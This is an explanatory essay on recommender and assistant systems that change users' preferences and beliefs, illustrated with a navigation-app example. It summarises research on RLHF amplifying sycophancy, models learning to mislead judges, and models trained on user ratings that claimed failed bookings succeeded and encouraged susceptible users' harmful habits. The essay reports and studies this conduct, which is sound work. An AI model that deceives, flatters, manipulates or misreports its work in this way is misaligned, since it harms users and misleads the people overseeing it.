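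The running example is a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects results, so she may have a control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects results, but her decision doesn't affect illness, so she has no control incentive on it.

In their diagram of a social media feed, one arrow runs from the posts the system selects to the user's opinions, and another runs from her opinions to her clicks, which are the reward. In the driver's app, the explanation can change how much weight she gives to scenery, which affects her approval and therefore the reward. The explanation can also affect her approval by changing her beliefs about the roads, which the app can do by reporting real roadworks or by inventing some.

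Carey and colleagues prove that a control incentive is possible exactly when such a path exists. Whether the incentive is present in a given case depends on the size of the effects involved. If explanations barely affect how much drivers care about scenery, the app has little to gain from changing that preference. The analysis also assumes a system capable enough to find whatever raises its reward, though the system doesn't need a plan or even a concept of the user's opinion.

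### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Changing someone may cost a system reward at first and pay off later. To study this, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. In the standard model, the agent takes an action *a* in a state *s*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and a fixed function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the reward. Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has two new features:

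- The transition rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person, so the agent's action can change both.
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so the same event can be good according to one θ and bad according to another.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his natural state.

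Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that moment. If leaving him alone scores 0, influencing him at every one of *H* steps earns

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

Influencing Bob at every step gives a total reward of −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three and 800 over ten. Over more than two steps, the best policy is therefore to influence him every time, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks.

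They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can switch only once. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the switch than it ever could without switching the person, every optimal policy over a long enough period will cause the switch. Any reward lost in causing the switch is lost only once, so it matters less as the period grows.

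How training changes the driver's preferences depends on what the company rewards. If the app earns a point whenever she accepts the motorway, it gains when her scenery weight falls from 3 to below 2. If its reward is her own score for each trip, it gains by making her fonder of the sea. At a weight of 5, she would score the same drive along the coast road at −10 instead of −30. Training on approval can therefore move users towards whichever objective is easiest to satisfy, which may differ from both their original objective and the one the company wrote down.

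### Eight ways to score a changing person

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences works if he starts in his natural state. Each conspiracy theory then scores −100 however he later feels about it, so the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he returns to his natural state by chance, it will try to change him back. Asking him again every so often may not help, because a Bob who has been kept in that state will ask for more conspiracy theories.

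Scoring by initial preferences can push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system scored by his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though he rates every step at −10.

They compare eight objectives a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the system does about a change | Main weakness |
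|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Causes it if it pays off in time | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Causes it if she will then look back more favourably | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Ignores it when scoring | Locks in a bad start, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Follows only the changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and still fails Derek |
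| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for one step | Ignores any later benefit of causing it | Less capable, and still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Causes or resists it, whichever serves that set | Somebody has to choose the set |
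| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Causes it only if no set rates the result worse than doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The "UD" in the last row stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy meets this standard if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet it, the designer picks one that cannot be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another.

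Suppose the driver's weight can only be 3 or 1, and that she would take the coast road without the app. On a day with roadworks, sending her down the motorway improves her trip from −60 to −40 with a weight of 3 and from −80 to −40 with a weight of 1, so the app may do it. On a clear day, the motorway is 10 worse with a weight of 3 and 10 better with a weight of 1, so the app must leave her on the coast road. That seems sensible for a driver, but Bob's two selves disagree about everything the system could do, so it can do nothing for him.

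All eight fall short because the mathematics doesn't show whether a change is good. Bob's numbers would also fit a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Most people would want a tutor to persist with the boy and a recommender system to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat both cases alike. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers can fit a different story, and they conclude that designers have to choose between being too cautious and judging which influence is acceptable.

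The researchers give counterexamples, which do not rule out a ninth objective that could succeed. The counterexamples rely on small invented cases in which the system knows exactly how people will change. The researchers say this assumption makes the problem easier, so the failures are not due to missing data. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat people who change.

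### Judging an explanation before or after reading it

In another example from the paper, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant had eased her worries about her health in the meantime, she might be happy with both the meal and the assistant, but her earlier self would be horrified.

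Explanations raise the same problem. A user can rate an explanation only after reading it, and by then it may have changed the standard she uses to rate it.

| What the explanation did | Gain from taking the motorway, by her old weight | Gain by her new weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reported real roadworks | +20 | +20 |
| Lowered her weight from 3 to 1 | −10 | +10 |

A thumbs-up after the trip would be deserved in the first row and misleading in the second. Asking her in advance would not solve this, because before she hears about the roadworks, she would object to the motorway in both cases.

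The formal model puts beliefs and preferences together in θ, which makes the difficulty look worse than it is. It treats a driver who has heard about the roadworks and one who hasn't as two evaluators who disagree, even though both would agree that the better-informed one should decide. Separating beliefs from preferences allows a mixed standard, which scores the trip by the later facts and the earlier weights. This standard gives the right result in both rows of the table, but it doesn't work well for the driver who came to care about the villagers' sleep, because it would hold her to the weights she had before she thought about them.

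Training methods seldom use such a mixture. When companies train language models, raters usually read complete answers and say which they prefer. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because an answer may already have influenced the raters by the time they judge it.

### How a small bias in the ratings grows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into behaviour in two stages. First, a reward model learns to predict which answers raters prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if raters lean slightly towards answers that agree with a user's false belief.

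In the idealised version of the second stage, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* becomes

π_β(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(β*r*(*x*, *y*))

where π_base is the model before this training, *r* is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training. Any behaviour becomes more common if it goes along with a higher value of *e*^(β*r*) among the original model's answers.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose all the agreeing answers to a prompt are equally good in the raters' eyes, as are all the correcting ones, and raters prefer an agreeing answer with probability *p*. With the usual reward model,

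new odds of agreeing = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^β

If the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the trained model agrees 39% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 76% at β = 5. A mild preference among raters can thus lead the model to agree most of the time. If the original model never agreed, the trained model wouldn't either, because this kind of training amplifies what a model already does.

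Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models have such a bias. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model produce several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, but less often on the rest, so it made the model more truthful on most questions.

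Agreeing with a user is in one sense the opposite of changing her, but the result covers any behaviour that raters favour. If drivers preferred explanations that made the motorway sound sensible, training would produce more of those too.

### Convincing without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing than correct. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Paid judges evaluated each model's output before and after RLHF, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. After RLHF, the first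 model invented more convincing evidence for its answers, and the second wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' simple tests.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passages. The language model received only the opening of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When the researchers supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that could handle it, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

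Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice. Their view seems right, since the judges in that experiment did accept more wrong answers, but from models whose training gave them little chance to do better.

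The flawed version, in which the reward model scores answers without access to the story, may be the closer match for disagreements about values. A story can be supplied to the reward model, but no document records how much a particular driver values a sea view. A reward model that scores the app's arguments about scenery will therefore always lack the information it needs to check them.

### Training on the users' own ratings

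Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users rate answers about their own lives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on users' ratings might do. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

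- When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that it had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, it learned to encourage them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.

The last case comes closest to changing the user. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, so the model earned more reward by first influencing their decision.

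The researchers then changed the harmful-habit conversations so that only some users were susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual about this model. A company that checked only the model's average behaviour would probably miss the problem too.

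These experiments show that a common type of training can produce such strategies when the ratings reward them. They don't show how often real ratings reward them, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and the researchers call the smoking set-up unrealistic. The experiments measured only what the simulated users did and how they rated it, so they don't show whether what people want changes in a lasting way.

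*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a chatbot and flagged those with the potential to disempower the user. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This is a correlation, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Still, a company training on those ratings would be rewarding some of the conversations it should worry about most. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the best-known case in which such ratings contributed to a fault in a public product.

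### Shorter and longer horizons

One proposed remedy is to make systems optimize only for the immediate future. A system that optimizes one step ahead does not influence Bob, because the immediate reward for doing so is −100. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, and a system trained over a shorter period cannot learn them.

But training with a short horizon leaves out the later harms of influence as well as the later benefits. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Williams and colleagues found that systems trained with horizons of only one or two steps lied and gave harmful encouragement. Horizons of up to ten steps made training unstable and did not add much harm, though a better training method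 might change that.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that users later regret, but it won't detect a lasting change in what users want. For example, a driver whose scenery weight has fallen to 1 will still be satisfied with the motorway a year later.

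### Scoring by a fixed model of the user

Carey and colleagues suggest removing the last arrow in the path. The feed's designers could reward it for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, rather than for her actual clicks. The feed would then get no reward for changing her opinions. In the driver's case, the company would measure her weight once, find that it is 3, and score the coast road at −30 and the motorway at −40 on every clear day, whatever she later says.

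The predictions must not include the influence that the designers want to exclude. If the company fits its model to people who have used the feed for months, the "original" opinions it predicts will already include the feed's effects. Carey and colleagues suggest learning the model from people who have each seen only one post. They also warn that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. An app with no incentive to change her opinion of scenery might still have an incentive to change her mood, with much the same result.

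A frozen model brings back the problem of initial reward, because it cannot adapt to a driver who has changed for good reasons. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that preferences shift with expertise and circumstances, and that systems should keep learning each person's. She accepts that this risks lock-in and manipulation but thinks developers can manage both by allowing personalisation only within safety limits that apply to everyone. The 2% result is a reason to doubt that this will be easy. With more information about each user, a model can predict more accurately who will reward bad advice, whereas it usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers.

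### Penalties and filters

A designer could instead let the reward follow the user and charge the system for changing her:

reward = acceptances − λ × |her weight with the app − her weight without it|

Suppose the driver never accepts the motorway when the weight is 3 and always accepts it when the weight is just below 2. A shift of about 1 is then enough to make the driver accept the motorway on every trip. If the penalty applies only once, λ has to be above 100 to deter the shift over 100 trips, and above 1,000 over 1,000 trips. If the penalty applies on every trip for as long as the shift lasts, any λ above 1 is enough.

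Setting λ is easier than finding out what her weight would have been without the app. The company could estimate an average from similar drivers who don't use it, but couldn't estimate hers individually. The penalty also applies to good influence, including the argument about the villagers. And it covers only the kind of influence the designer thought of. The app could leave her weight unchanged and get the same acceptances by making her believe that the coast road is slower than it is.

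Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, which subtracts just enough reward from answers that endorse a false belief to stop training from making them more common. In the simplified case above, the deduction is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the model still agrees 30% of the time, as it did before. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires software that can detect agreement, even when a model conveys it only by choosing what to mention, and a model may learn during training to exploit that software's mistakes.

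Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety data into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

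## Using explanations to correct the machine's objective

Penalties and filters are meant to stop training from rewarding changes in the user. They don't correct the system's objective, so an app that gives scenery too little weight will keep doing so. Other researchers treat a disagreement between the user and the system as evidence that the system's objective is wrong, and some use explanations to find and fix the error.

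### A stated objective as evidence

This work goes back to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which argues that a machine should treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, written with particular situations in mind, rather than take it literally. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to move quickly through an area of lawns and dirt paths while keeping off the grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so her reward function ignores it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in.

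A robot that considers how Alice chose the function can do better. Her test grounds had no lava, so a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her choice is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. The method assumes that

P(stated weights | true weights) ∝ *e*^(β*V*)

where *V* is how well the robot would do in the test environment, by the designer's true objective, if it followed the stated one. The constant β represents her skill at writing objectives. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to work back from the stated weights to the true ones.

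Suppose the programmer of the driver's app could choose a scenery weight of 1 or 3, and he chose 1. Before taking his choice into account, the app assigns a 50% probability to each weight being the one he wanted, and β is 0.1. If he tested the app on the trip to the coast, a programmer who wanted 1 would have chosen it 73% of the time, while one who wanted 3 would have chosen 1 in 27% of cases, because that gives him a trip worth −40 instead of −30. His choice therefore raises the probability that he wanted 1 from 50% to 73%. But if he tested the app only on city streets with no scenery, both weights would have produced the same routes, so the probability stays at 50%.

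Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning. Their robot considers a range of plausible objectives and picks the plan whose worst score across them is highest. In simulations, it reliably avoided lava when it could recognise lava as a separate type of ground. The task was much harder when it relied on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets.

Caution doesn't put the driver on the coast road, though. If the app treats both 1 and 3 as possible weights, the coast road is worth either −50 or −30, while the motorway is worth −40 in both cases. The worst-case rule therefore picks the motorway, as the faulty objective did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. They tested the method without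 human designers. The method infers what the programmer wanted, which may not be what the driver wants.

### Goals that rest on false beliefs

People often choose a goal for a machine based on how they expect the machine to pursue it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) considers what happens when that expectation is wrong. For example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting good tea, but the robot uses the nearest leaves, which are poor. The paper defines a stated goal *G* as misaligned with the true goal *G*\* if the robot has a plan that achieves *G* but not *G*\*.

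Mechergui and Sreedharan think the robot is bound to fail if it simply asks her whether she has left anything out. She would never think to specify that the tea should contain water, because she can't imagine making it any other way. She can answer a question about a particular fact, such as whether she would mind tea without water, but the robot may have a great many facts to ask about.

Their solution is to learn from a plan that she suggests. She tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top of the cupboard and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which she doesn't know. It can still simulate the plan in her model of the robot and list everything that would be true at the end. If the plan would give her what she wants, her true goal must include the stated goal and cannot go beyond this list:

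*G* ⊆ *G*\* ⊆ everything she expects to be true at the end

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Check that the robot can achieve the stated goal at all.
2. Look for a plan that achieves everything on the list. If there is one, carry it out, since it must satisfy her.
3. Otherwise, ask whether she cares about particular facts, starting with those whose answers are likely to be most useful.
4. Stop when a plan covers everything she might still want, or when she insists on something the robot can't do.

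The robot also uses the effort her plan takes as evidence about her goal. Someone who sends a robot up a ladder probably wants something at the top, so a fact is more likely to be part of her goal if it would explain the effort. In the tea example, the algorithm asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible eight.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. It needed no questions in 13 of them, because the robot could achieve everything the user expected. In the five block-stacking problems, it asked nearly every available question. The simulated users were copies of the robot's model with parts randomly deleted, so the results show how many questions the algorithm can avoid, but not whether people's plans reveal their goals.

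### Expectations instead of rewards

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions. A supervisor wants a robot to press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but she has mixed them up. She rewards the robot for pressing the switch she believes is safe, so the robot presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

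The paper defines four terms. A policy here is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state.

- An *expectation* limits how often the robot should be in certain states, such as never in the unsafe one.
- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the robot might choose under it meets her expectations in her own model of the task.
- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot's model breaks an expectation.
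- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all her expectations in the robot's model.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes every reward function the user would accept is misspecified. In their example, the supervisor will accept only a reward for pressing the wrong switch. They conclude that a robot should not look for a single true reward function that holds in both models. The proof works because rewards in the example attach to pressing switches. If the supervisor could reward the robot for reaching the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. The result is still a useful warning, since people often reward the means they have in mind and not the end.

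The robot doesn't know her expectations, but it can infer candidates from her reward function. To do so, it describes a policy by how often it takes each action *a* in each state *s*, written *x*(*s*, *a*), with later visits counting for less. It can then find the best policy by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers handle well:

maximise Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

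subject, for every state *s*, to

Σₐ *x*(*s*, *a*) = start(*s*) + γ Σ *x*(*s*′, *a*′) *T*(*s*′, *a*′, *s*)

Here *r* is the reward, start(*s*) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, *T* is the probability of moving from *s*′ to *s* after action *a*′, and γ is the discount on later visits. The constraint ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it arrives there.

The robot first solves this program in the user's model. For each state, it then checks whether any optimal policy visits it and whether all of them do. If none do, the user may want the robot to avoid the state. If all do, she may want the robot to go there. The robot then solves another program, in its own model, to find a policy that satisfies all these possible preferences, with a penalty for each one the policy violates. If the penalty is zero, the robot follows the policy. Otherwise, it asks the user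 about the states that caused the penalty and tries again.

In five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the method used between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took less than four minutes. An older query method solved none of the problems within half an hour. A simplified version of inverse reward design was much faster but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

That comparison favours the new method because only it could ask questions. The new method broke no expectations because the computer answered every question correctly and supplied the user's mistaken model in full. With real people, the robot would have to estimate their beliefs, a problem Mechergui and Sreedharan leave to other work. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) extends the approach to intermediate goals that the user never stated.

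In model reconciliation, the robot uses the same picture of the user's beliefs to find and correct those that make its plan look wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan aim to "invert the process". Their robot uses those beliefs to work out what she was trying to achieve, then changes its own plan. Unlike in explicable planning, it doesn't need to behave as she expects. It can fetch the good tea leaves by any method, and she may go on believing that it can climb ladders.

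### Explanations that invite correction

In these methods, the robot asks questions but explains little. It can also explain what it has failed to learn. Suppose someone teaches a robot to carry coffee by guiding its arm, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been busy keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this ambiguity as

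P(movement) ∝ *e*^(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is the weight she gives it, and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it while teaching. The two unknowns appear only as a product, so a low weight looks the same as low attention. Their software picks out features that vary a lot between demonstrations. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

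Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each person taught the arm after a bare request, after watching it carry out its current plan, and after an explanation that named the feature it had not learned. The researchers chose the feature, so the explanation was always right. On a scale where 1 is the full range of scores, the learned objective improved by 0.021 after explanations. It got worse by 0.018 after bare requests and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

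Much of this gain came from the software treating demonstrations given after an explanation mainly as evidence about the named feature. Without this adjustment, the objective got worse by 0.017 even with explanations, and when the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The adjustment is reasonable after an explanation, because the robot has told the person what to concentrate on. The study is therefore fair evidence that explanations make demonstrations easier to interpret, but weak evidence that they make people better teachers.

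*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes using explanations to test an objective before the system acts on it. Suppose a self-driving car learns from trips on which every dog it meets is with a person. It may learn to stop for people with dogs but not for a dog on its own. Watching the car on similar trips would not reveal the mistake, because both the correct rule and this one fit the data. But an explanation of the car's score for a person with a dog would reveal it by showing the low weight on the dog. A tester rejects that explanation, the system generates another based on a different possible objective, and she picks the better of the two. The system then updates the objective and generates a new explanation.

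The driver could test her app by having it show how it scores routes, which is to subtract 1 for each minute and add 1 for each point of scenery. She would reject this and choose an alternative that adds 3 for each point of scenery.

Under ideal conditions, each comparison halves the set of possible objectives on average, so seven comparisons would eliminate about 99% of them. In practice, Mahmud and colleagues used 64 comparisons for simple objectives and 256 for complex ones. They tested the method in five simulated settings, one of which included dogs. In that setting, a car that learned only from trips lost 4.19 points on average, while one that also learned from comparisons of explanations lost 2.01, close to the minimum possible loss of 2.00.

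The type of explanation mattered a great deal. When explanations showed how strongly each feature affected the score but not in which direction, the car learned that dogs were important but not whether to stop for them. It lost 15.6 points, far more than with no explanations. An app that only highlights "scenery" as an important factor could mislead its driver in the same way. The paper reports no study with human testers, who might also reject good explanations or approve bad ones.

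*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested people in a game where three robot scouts look for a safe path across a map. The scouts have to balance saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources, but only the player knows how important each goal is. Each scout proposes a move, the player accepts or rejects it, and the scouts revise their estimate of her priorities. They also assume that she chooses her answers to teach them, so they learn from what she could have accepted but didn't.

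The 135 participants formed three equal groups. One saw only proposals. Another also saw a brief reason, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. The third saw a fuller explanation that included drawbacks, such as less exploration. Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

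By the end of the game, the scores were about 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full explanations. If there are no ties, a score of 0.5 means that the scouts ranked three quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. But full explanations helped players work out what the scouts thought the players' priorities were, while players who saw only proposals got no better at this during the game.

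These results support using explanations to get useful corrections. The scouts learned by the same method in all three groups, so the improvement must have come from how players responded. But the researchers assigned the players' priorities and kept them on screen throughout the game. A player could check the right answer whenever she judged a proposal, while a driver has to work out for herself how much a view matters to her.

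### Dialogue in both directions

A conversation between a person and a robot can correct whichever of them is missing something. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a person and a robot who each start with incomplete facts about a task, such as hosting a dinner party. The person can interrupt when something seems wrong, and the robot asks for clarification when she does something unexpected. A language model decides which of them lacks a fact and supplies it. If the person was missing it, the robot tells her and asks her to repeat it back.

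The aim is to minimise

*d*(her prediction of the robot, what it does) + *d*(its prediction of her, what she does)

where *d* measures the difference between two ways of behaving. This can reach zero while the two still disagree. The driver and the app might each predict perfectly which road the other prefers.

Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment but report no results. It would cover only cases where both sides' information is correct but incomplete, so the full truth is everything either of them knows. A language model can combine "the oven is broken" and "one guest is vegetarian" this way, but it can't combine scenery weights of 3 and 1 by adding one to the other. The facts in the proposal can include preferences, so a careless model might also tell the driver that she was missing the fact that a point of scenery is worth one minute.

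*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also allows both the person's and the robot's models to change, for robots that a person guides one action at a time. The robot has general knowledge about objects, beliefs about the current scene, and a model of what its actions require and do. If it can't find a green mug, the person and the robot can work out what it has misidentified. These models describe the world and the robot's abilities, so correcting them doesn't change anyone's priorities.

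In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the user can argue with the machine, but this changes only her understanding of its reasoning, not the machine itself. She asks for reasons and raises objections, and the machine supports its claims or rebuts hers. The conversation ends when she says she understands, even if she disagrees.

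The paper proves that every such conversation succeeds, meaning that the user can derive the machine's decision from her updated picture. Like the logical version of model reconciliation, the proof relies on an update that deletes whatever conflicts with the machine's statements. In one worked example, the machine has no answer to the user's last objection, but the update still deletes the rule behind it. Deleting the rule makes sense if the aim is to record what the machine believes, but not if the aim is to record what the user wants.

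Ninety-seven people tested the method on a story about a household robot that had lost its internet connection. Those who could ask questions scored 2.60 out of 4 on a comprehension test, compared with 0.30 for those who got a single explanation. The 0.30 is well below the average of 1 that guessing would give, since each question had four options. The story probably led people towards particular wrong answers that the single explanation didn't correct, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary explanations.

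None of these projects measured what users themselves wanted both before and after the exchange.

| Project | What can change in the machine | What can change in the user | What the researchers did about her own objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merker and colleagues | Learned weights | What she attends to while teaching | Told everyone the same four aims |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Learned objective | Nothing, by assumption | Assumed that the tester knows the right one |
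| Yuan and colleagues | Estimate of her priorities | Her picture of that estimate | Assigned it |
| Moorman and colleagues | Its facts, including her preferences | Her facts | Proposed to test her knowledge and attitudes to the robot |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Nothing | Her picture of its reasoning | Tested comprehension and satisfaction |

Assigning an objective makes it possible to check whether a machine has learned it, but it also rules out the case that matters most for the driver, in which the exchange changes the objective the machine is learning.

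### Corrections from a user who has changed

If months of messages about minutes saved have lowered the driver's scenery weight from 3 to 1.5, an app that asks her for that weight will be told 1.5. It will then use 1.5 and, with her approval, keep recommending the motorway.

The problem can also develop while the app is learning. Suppose she starts at 3 and the app at 1. Each month the app closes a share *p* of the gap between them by learning from her corrections, while its explanations lead her to close a share *q*. They end up agreeing on a weight of

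(3*p* + *q*) / (*p* + *q*)

If the app closes half of the gap each month and she closes a tenth, both end up at 2.67, and she still gets the coast road. If the app closes a tenth and she closes three tenths, both end up at 1.5, and she gets the motorway. The app's final estimate of her weight is exact in both cases, so a measure of agreement like the one in the scouting game could not distinguish them, but a record of her weight from before she used the app could show how far it had moved in each.

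Even a neutral question can influence the answer. When the robot arm named one feature, participants' demonstrations varied more on the other features, which suggests that participants paid less attention to those. Merker and colleagues allow for this by giving the other features less weight as evidence. Otherwise, a system might infer that people had stopped caring about them.

### Faults the user cannot see

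Users can correct only the mistakes they notice, and participants who watched the robot arm carry out its plan often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

Explanations can help people correct a machine's objective, but they can also hide a fault in it. Medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment gave up correct answers after reading fluent arguments for wrong ones, and a tester might approve a faulty objective for the same reason. Approval would be especially likely with Yang and colleagues' adjusted explanations, which showed people their own criteria in place of the AI's.

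A mistaken approval can rule out the correct objective. The version that Mahmud and colleagues use for simple objectives treats an approved explanation as a perfect description of what the tester wants, and assigns zero probability to any objective that would produce a different explanation. If the driver glances at "scenery: +1" and approves it because it looks reasonable, the app will rule out her true weight of 3. Treating approvals as uncertain evidence would let later answers undo the error, but the app would need to ask more questions.

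### When the user is wrong about the facts

A machine that always defers to its user will act on her factual mistakes. Suppose roadworks have slowed the coast road to 90 minutes, and the driver, who hasn't heard about them, rejects the motorway. If the app assumes that she knows about the delay, it will infer that 10 points of scenery are worth more than 50 minutes to her, which puts her weight on scenery above 5. It will then send her along the coast, which is worth −60 by her own objective, when the motorway is worth −40. It will also keep suggesting long scenic detours after the roadworks end.

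If the app takes into account that she expects the drive to take 60 minutes, it can infer only that her weight is above 2. This is why Mechergui and Sreedharan model the user's beliefs. The app can then report the roadworks and let her choose again, which corrects her belief without treating her taste as an error.

Their 2024 algorithm can still act on a mistaken belief, however, because it asks questions only when it can't satisfy every goal it infers the driver might have. Suppose there are no roadworks, but the driver wrongly believes that the coast road is quicker than the motorway, and she asks for the fastest route. In her model, the best route follows the coast and avoids the motorway, so the app infers that she may want to visit the coast and may want to avoid the motorway. The coast road satisfies both possible goals, so the app recommends it without asking. This happens to suit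 her if she wants to see the sea, but if she is late for a meeting, she loses 20 minutes. The app could have prevented this by telling her how long each road takes.

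## Which party should change

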